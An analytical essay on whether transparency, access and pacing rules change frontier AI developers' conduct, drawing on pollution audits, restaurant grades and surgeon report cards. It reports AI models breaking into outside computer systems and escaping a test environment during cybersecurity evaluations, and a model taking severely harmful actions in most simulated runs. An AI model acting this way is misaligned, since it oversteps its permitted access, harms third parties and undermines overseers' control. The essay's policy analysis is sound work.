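# Whether transparency and access rules change the conduct of frontier AI developers

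## How rules on disclosure, access and pace could change a developer's conduct

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Several recent laws cover these companies. The European Union's obligations for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California enacted a transparency law, SB 53, that September, and New York followed with its RAISE Act in December. These laws mostly let each company decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but require it to write down its method, publish part of it and tell a regulator when something goes seriously wrong. Proposals from late 2026 go further and would put outside auditors inside the companies or limit how quickly they may make their models more capable.

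Developers hold most of the evidence about the dangers of what they build. A rule on disclosure, access or pace can change their conduct only if it gets some of that evidence to people who can use it, or limits what developers do without relying on that evidence.

### What only the developer knows

Outsiders usually get access to a model only when it is released, and by then its developer may have been using it for weeks. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic's staff had the company's Mythos model about a month before the US government knew of it.

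Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system change code or start training runs. Outsiders can learn about a public product from user complaints, press coverage and academic tests, but they have none of these for an internal one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. A law limited to models used only internally would miss a public chatbot that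 also writes the training code for its successor.

Safeguard failures can also stay hidden. Anthropic disclosed one in a risk report, a developer's periodic assessment of the danger from all its models, including unreleased ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting disabled both the filters and the logging.

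Developers sometimes do not know what their own records contain. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside computer systems during a cybersecurity test in January, although the company had held the transcripts for seven months. The public may therefore be unaware of an incident because the developer has not disclosed it or because nobody has looked for it in the developer's records.

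Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts both the initial training and later fine-tuning, in floating-point operations (FLOP), with totals written as powers of ten, such as 10^26. Companies know the figure for each of their models, but Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no direct company report for any model on a timeline of the leading ones. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and almost every leading model of the past year has no estimate at all. Ritchie wants the number because it would help to separate two explanations of progress. Chip factories and electricity grids limit the speed of progress if it comes from more computing power, but far less limits it if it comes from better methods. Secrecy on this scale is fairly new. In 2020 OpenAI published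 the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for restoring that norm.

Companies also keep secret how they divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate a possible disclosure with an invented company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research (work meant to make models more able), 19% on serving customers and 4% on running safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell how close these figures are to those of a real company.

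### Three kinds of rule

A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish information or report it to an authority. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and keep sensitive details for regulators and trusted third parties, since a full description of a safeguard also helps anyone trying to evade it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) puts more weight on publication, because public information lets journalists, civil society and academics join governments in holding a company to account.

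An access rule requires a developer to let outsiders inspect or use its models, records or premises. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would station independent auditors inside the companies. An inspector can look for things that nobody wrote down, whereas a disclosure rule leaves the wording to the company. So far most access has been voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment in early 2026, but each could withdraw without the public learning of it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested.

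A pace rule limits how fast capability grows. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability is developed. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would do this by capping research compute and making developers wait before they use a new model to automate their own research. A pace rule usually needs disclosure and access rules too, since nobody can enforce a cap on compute without figures for its use and someone able to check them.

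### Routes from rule to conduct

The most familiar way for disclosure to change a developer's conduct is through pressure. When a developer publishes something embarrassing, customers, employees, journalists or politicians make it harder to carry on as before. For instance, after Anthropic answered questions about its cybersecurity incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar used the company's own dates in a letter to point out that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months.

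Disclosure creates pressure only when its audience can act on the information, and many disclosure laws never reach such an audience. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen transparency policies and found the information often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, had earlier argued that such policies work only when the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both those who use it and those who disclose it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, cite evidence that an American rule on chemical hazards at work influenced employers more than employees, and had more effect where a union could interpret the data. Few buyers of a chatbot will read an assessment of catastrophic risk, so in AI the job of interpreting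 disclosures probably falls to specialist researchers, reporters and the developer's own staff.

Disclosure rules can change a company's conduct directly by making it liable for what it promises. Under SB 53 a developer writes its own frontier AI framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must then follow it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that promised a certain test and skipped it would be in breach, even though the law doesn't itself require that test. This works only if the promise is specific enough to be broken and someone can check whether it was kept. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast a restaurant's calorie count, which a laboratory can check, with a doctor's opinion that a patient suits a clinical trial, which nobody can. Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws call for confidential summaries of risk from internal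 use, without the underlying test data or an independent means of verification. Developers also have an incentive to make vague promises, because these are harder to break.

Writing down a procedure can change how the people who write it behave, even if nobody reads the result. Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker, two law professors, interviewed 20 professionals in the American mutual fund industry and summarise the results in *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Their interviewees admitted that few small investors read a prospectus. But the duty to keep it accurate gave the funds' lawyers the authority to tell a portfolio manager that he had departed from it, and the yearly update forced departments to compare the text with what they were doing. Lytton and Tucker say the effect depends on credible enforcement and the threat of shareholder lawsuits. Their evidence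 is also weak, because most of the interviewees make or oversee disclosures for a living, and interviews cannot show how the funds would have behaved without the duty.

Anthropic found the January break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing material for an outsider turned up something that the company's own earlier search had missed. No law required that exercise. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that rules requiring firms to plan, but letting them decide what the plans contain, suit industries where firms differ and regulators struggle to monitor results. Frontier AI is such an industry. The drawback of these rules is that nobody can say exactly what good management consists of. Disclosure can also make conduct worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe "moral licensing", in which an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest feels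 freer to act on it. A developer that has published a risk might similarly feel entitled to take it.

Disclosure can also change conduct indirectly, by giving governments the information they need to write later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy and late ones may leave society exposed, and it presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence in the meantime. For example, if incident reports showed that most break-ins began in badly configured test environments, a legislature could set standards for those environments. The government would need staff who understand the reports, and it would have to act before the technology makes the reports obsolete. It would also have to know what to ask for, a problem Kwon and Casper call circular because oversight of internal systems requires information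 that only oversight could compel.

Disclosure can also change a developer's conduct by assuring it about what its rivals are doing. Many people in these companies say they would like to slow down together. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support work on the tools for deliberate pacing. If audited figures showed that its competitors were keeping capabilities research below an agreed share of their computing power, a company could hold back without fearing that it was alone. An auditor would have to confirm both that the machines it can see do what the company claims and that the company has no others, which is why Lifland treats an inventory of all computing power as a requirement of nearly any pacing scheme.

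The same numbers could have the opposite effect if developers have not agreed to hold back. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer disclosed that it had shifted computing power towards internal research, competitors might speed up their own. I expect the direction of the effect to depend on whether the disclosure comes with a limit, or at least a credible promise of one.

A direct prohibition does not depend on how outsiders react. Under SB 27, for example, a large developer that spent more than the permitted share of its computing power on frontier research would be breaking the law, whatever its customers or competitors thought. But a prohibition does need a definition that holds up against people who have a reason to get around it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two tests for such a definition: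 reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify a given activity, and the limit should still slow progress when companies relabel their work. Counting everything a developer does as capabilities research would pass both tests, they observe, but would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public. They propose a narrower definition and deliberately accept some unfairness in it, because they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that is.

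### Four kinds of effect

A rule can succeed on one of these routes without reducing the danger, so it helps to specify which of four effects a piece of evidence concerns. An effect on publication is a change in what the developer tells the public or the authorities. An effect on procedure is a change in how its staff work, such as what they test, monitor or escalate. An effect on decisions is a change in whether, when or how the company trains, uses or releases a model. An effect on harm is a change in the damage that people inside or outside the company suffer.

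After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30. It later changed its procedures by tightening its monitoring and setting requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without safeguards. A temporary halt in training would count as a decision rather than a change of procedure, but the evidence for it here is a short AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

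The only evidence on harm is a proxy, Anthropic's simulation of one of the incidents. Its model Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The difference is large, but Anthropic is cautious about how far it carries over to the real world, and the simulation does not measure how many real break-ins were avoided.

Publication is the easiest of the four to observe and to produce. Critics quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that brings no substantive change. Coglianese argues in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* that the best indicators almost always measure the problem a regulation was meant to solve, which for most of these laws is catastrophic harm. But catastrophes are rare, so a few years would probably pass without one under a good rule, a useless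 rule or no rule.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Coglianese also advises evaluators to imitate a laboratory experiment as closely as they can by comparing those subject to a rule with similar parties who are not. This is hard to do for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, they differ in many ways, and the same laws apply to most of them at about the same time. A rule can also have effects outside its jurisdiction, since a framework that a company publishes for California can be read anywhere and may govern the company's work everywhere.

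In the summer of 2026, several possible causes of changes in developers' conduct overlapped. California had already enacted SB 53 when OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began to review its own transcripts two days later, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident prompted the review. The employees' open letter appeared at the end of the month. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed. Anthropic announced further changes on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

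The order of events does not establish how much the law influenced either company. If OpenAI made its disclosure because the law required it, the law was also partly responsible for Anthropic's review. The law had little effect if OpenAI would have made the disclosure anyway, either because Hugging Face knew or because staying silent looked worse.

Incident counts alone cannot show whether rules change developers' conduct, because rules that make companies look harder for incidents also lead them to find more. Anthropic's total, for example, rose from three to four without any new break-in. A rise in reported incidents after a law takes effect may mean that models have become more dangerous, that detection has improved, or both.

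Comparisons over time and between places can still help show whether a rule changed a developer's conduct. If a developer made a change before a rule existed, the rule cannot explain much of it unless the developer expected the rule. A change that goes well beyond what a rule requires also needs a further explanation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examines how companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and the UK or withheld them altogether. The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so if a company holds a model back from both, the Act cannot be the whole reason.

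## What disclosure and audit rules did in other industries

Some older industries have hundreds or thousands of regulated firms, so researchers could compare firms or places under a disclosure or audit rule with similar ones outside it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists ran a randomised experiment on pollution audits and measured the pollution itself.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

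In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, auditors needed certification, could lose it for filing false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

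*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

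Near the end of the study, the researchers sent the same engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

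About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. A plant that exceeded the limit by less than 50% faced a closure warning or a power cut less than 10% of the time, while a plant at more than ten times the limit faced one over 70% of the time. Plants seem to have responded to the penalties they expected rather than to the legal limit. The size of the average effect also depends somewhat on extremely high readings at a few comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it by nearly half.

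The experiment cannot show which part of the package caused the change. Reported pollution rose sharply at the treated plants when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that step. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher fees without rechecks would let auditors take the money and still report falsely, while rechecks alone would leave plants free to hire auditors known for leniency. Even the full package did not end false reporting, and two years is too short to tell whether the people doing the rechecks would eventually collude with the auditors.

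### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator, restaurant grades rely on customers. In late 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display the results of their existing hygiene inspections as a letter in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the effects using inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

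Higher inspection scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which lenient scoring could not distort. They found that admissions fell 20% in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, and took this as evidence that hygiene had improved.

The health finding became famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and Fung, Graham and Weil made the Los Angeles cards their model of well-designed disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader initially accepted the finding too, as they explain in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They were planning a randomised trial of grading around Seattle and wanted to use hospital admissions as the outcome. They calculated that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, which made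 them wonder how anyone had detected one in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added decades of laboratory-confirmed illness reports. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state shortly before the grade cards were introduced, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single large egg ranch. Illness then fell across Southern California, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. In Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate dropped by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When the researchers applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, as though those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found about the same apparent effect. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties directly,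 the effect disappeared.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agree that the fall is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the larger drop in Orange County and with a decline that began before 1998. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no statistically significant evidence of them. Their reanalysis is more convincing than the reply, but it shows only that the evidence for a health benefit is weak, not that there was no benefit.

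Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital figures were the main reason to believe that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens, so doubts about those figures also weaken that belief. The Transparency Policy Project also cites some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and research that found grade inflation in San Diego. The evidence that customers respond to scores is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, in which posting hygiene scores cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions there by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another.

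### Self-reported pollution in the United States

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the closest of these cases to an AI transparency law, since it makes companies report on themselves. Under a 1986 law, American manufacturers must report each plant's yearly releases of each listed chemical, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The totals have fallen a great deal. They fell by 1.7 billion pounds from 1988 to the early 1990s, according to *Toxic Substances*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They fell a further 30% between 2001 and 2010, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution*.

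These figures are weaker evidence than the results from Gujarat. The law covered manufacturers across the country, so there is no obvious group of similar plants to compare them with, and comparing totals before and after the law cannot separate the effect of publication from that of other pollution rules or lower production. The plants also report their own numbers, which are often estimates, and GAO found it difficult to determine whether the reductions were valid and permanent.

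Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the reports against the EPA's own air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings. They also tested the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many naturally occurring sets of figures in which 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. Invented or rounded numbers tend to break this pattern, and the reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit it. Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants probably gave inaccurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. So some of the celebrated reduction did not happen, but these findings don't show how much.

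Errors can also overstate pollution. A reporter for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, looked into an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it did not exist. The alarming data had been public on the EPA's website but had led to neither public outcry nor enforcement. In 2019, when the inventory was more than thirty years old, the EPA's inspector general warned that its public figures on hazardous releases from municipal sewage treatment works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

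### Surgeons and their sickest patients

Disclosure can also do harm when the figures are accurate. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that aren't in any database. A surgeon can therefore improve their score without operating any better by turning away patients who look riskier than their records suggest. This is more tempting for surgeons who do few operations, since a few unlucky deaths can rank a good surgeon near the bottom.

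Several early studies concluded that New York's report cards had greatly improved care. Most had measured the death rate only among patients who had bypass surgery, and that rate falls if surgeons avoid the sickest patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by also following elderly patients admitted with a heart attack, many of whom are candidates for a bypass. Hospitals have little chance to choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994, using each patient's hospital spending in the previous year as a measure of illness.

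By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such change. Surgeons did more bypasses, but the whole increase was among healthier people. Severely ill patients did become more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, as supporters had hoped. On balance, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

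Only two states adopted these report cards, so some other change in their hospitals could have affected the estimates, and Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusions to the short run. Still, severity fell among bypass patients but not among heart attack patients, which is hard to explain unless surgeons were selecting healthier patients.

### When disclosure changed conduct

Disclosure changed firms' conduct where people who received the information could act on it in ways that mattered to the firm. Diners could avoid a restaurant with a B grade. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Once reports of severe pollution became believable, plants therefore had reason to fear losing power.

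A measure needs to be simple enough for such people to act on, and hard to improve without reducing the harm. A letter grade in a window takes a second to read, and a pollution reading is either above the limit or below it. A surgeon's death rate is also simple, but publishing it backfired. Simplicity makes a number matter to the firm, which then has a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Leslie made a similar point about his own research to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), warning that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong.

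The Gujarat results also strongly support using auditors who do not depend on the firms they audit. Certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence had all failed while the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The experiment combined independence with rechecks and decent pay, however, so it does not support adopting independence alone.

### What does not carry over to frontier AI

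Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They studied 473 plants in Gujarat, enough to assign auditors at random and average out differences between plants. In frontier AI, the same few auditors would assess the same few companies repeatedly. They would also need time to learn how a frontier developer works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, but this also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the company. Outside evaluators of AI still depend on the developers for access.

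A harder problem is that no instrument measures catastrophic risk, and two competent evaluators can look at the same model and honestly disagree. With chimneys, an engineer could check the auditor's reading by returning to the same one ten days later with the same equipment. Paying AI auditors for accuracy makes little sense without an agreed answer to check their findings against.

Even harms far more common than AI catastrophes can vary too erratically to show whether disclosure works. Los Angeles had more than 200 hospital admissions a year for salmonella alone, but Ho and colleagues argue in *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* that sound study designs cannot reliably detect even a substantial effect of disclosure, because a few outbreaks account for most of the cases.

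The surgeons' response could carry over more easily. A developer judged on published safety tests might choose tests that its model is likely to pass, or avoid looking closely at abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, much as surgeons avoided patients who might worsen their figures. Regulators could limit this by picking some of the tests themselves. They could also use rechecks like Gujarat's for narrower facts that have a right answer, such as how much computing power a training run used, whether the company ran a test it had promised, or whether its filters were on.

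## Voluntary commitments and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Before the European Union's obligations took effect in August 2025, no law in Europe or the United States made frontier developers publish how they managed catastrophic risk. They published voluntarily, partly to keep promises to governments. Their conduct in those years is the baseline for judging the later laws.

### What companies promised

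In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. For each major new model, they would publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety tests, known as a system card or model card.

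The companies agreed to start immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

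At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signers promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in the assessment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which was held in France in February 2025. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

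Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count twelve companies that have published frameworks, starting with Anthropic in September 2023. The Seoul promise may explain some of the later ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs well before the summit, and Google released its own in the same month as the summit. The laws that now require these frameworks came later, so they cannot explain why the leading developers first wrote them.

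Companies were slower to give governments access. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let the British government's AI institute test models before release. Three of them had not given it that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Scores on the White House commitments

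To check which companies had kept the eight White House commitments, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to "empower" safety teams.

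The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

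Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but the individual scores they describe fit only the lower figure. A zero in this category is weak evidence of a broken promise, because some of the companies mostly do not develop models, all of them have good reason to keep their defences private, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated content is misleadingly high, since companies that made no audio or image models earned the points without having anything to label.

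These scores cannot show whether the commitments changed conduct, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September signers. Both groups had at least 15 months to act before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their practices already fit the commitments better.

### How the transparency index works

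The Foundation Model Transparency Index has run for longer and is meant to change what developers disclose by ranking them on it. Researchers at Stanford and other universities list 100 kinds of information about a developer's main model and give the developer one point for each kind it publishes. Roughly a third concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power. The rest cover the model's abilities, risks and release, how people use it, and how the developer handles misuse. The score measures openness rather than safety, so a company earns the same point whether the test results it publishes are alarming or reassuring.

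| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Indicators | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 12–54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | Original 100 | 58 | 33–85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 company reports, 6 compiled by researchers | Revised 100 | 41 | 14–95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped when it first appeared that the comparison would motivate companies to improve. The 2024 edition is good evidence that it did, at least for a while. The indicators had not changed, but the researchers now asked companies to write their own reports, which could include information that was not yet public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports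 that companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. For three smaller developers, this information accounted for about half their points.

The companies disclosed this information in documents written for the index, so it would probably not have come out then without the researchers' request. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. However, some of the new disclosures were not very revealing. For example, several companies gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create their training data.

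The average then fell by 17 points, but any of several changes in the 2025 edition could have lowered it without any company becoming more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added questions about how companies acquire data, how customers use their models and how the companies monitor models after release. They also made several indicators harder to satisfy. They scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and both received 14. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit a report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

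Some companies did disclose less, though. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it submitted a report both times, while Anthropic's fell by only 5 without one. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Amazon 2. Harder questions probably account for part of these losses, but companies could still answer them, since IBM scored 95.

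Scoring therefore seems to have increased disclosure in 2024, but the improvement did not last. The researchers' direct requests may have mattered more than the ranking, because companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher. In 2025, the researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. An A grade brought a Los Angeles restaurant more revenue than a B, but nobody has shown that a high transparency score brings an AI developer more customers.

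### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Its head of product for Gemini gave another explanation, calling the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the company's conduct.

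Google's first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, three weeks after the model's release. It was six pages long, and Google promised a detailed technical report only once the model family was generally available. The company called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). The longer report appeared in late June.

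The missing information was important. In a version of the card updated on May 9, Google reported that the model had not reached any of the dangerous capability levels in its framework. But the March version had triggered an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and Google planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards in response. The public had been able to use the model for more than three weeks before Google published this.

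Google also took months to say whether any government had tested the model, despite promising in Seoul to explain the role of outsiders. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google has since acknowledged that the institute received the model only after its public release.

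Neither the White House nor the Seoul promises set a deadline for the report, so Google could publish it late and still say it had complied. The lawmakers wanted Google to close this gap by treating a model as deployed once the public can use it, and by publishing its safety tests on a fixed timetable. Google's defence is weaker on the role of governments, because it did not answer when reporters asked about this directly.

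### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). But OpenAI had advertised it as better in several ways than GPT-4o, an earlier model for which it had published a risk assessment.

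The explanation is consistent with the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones. GPT-4.1 was clearly weaker than o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a system card. On one set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66% and o3 scored 83% in Google's comparison. OpenAI therefore probably did not break the White House promise, but the episode showed that the promise allowed a developer to make a widely used model more capable and publish nothing about its risks, as long as some other model was stronger.

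OpenAI did publish some safety results afterwards. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it also launched a website for its safety evaluations, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on an academic test of how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

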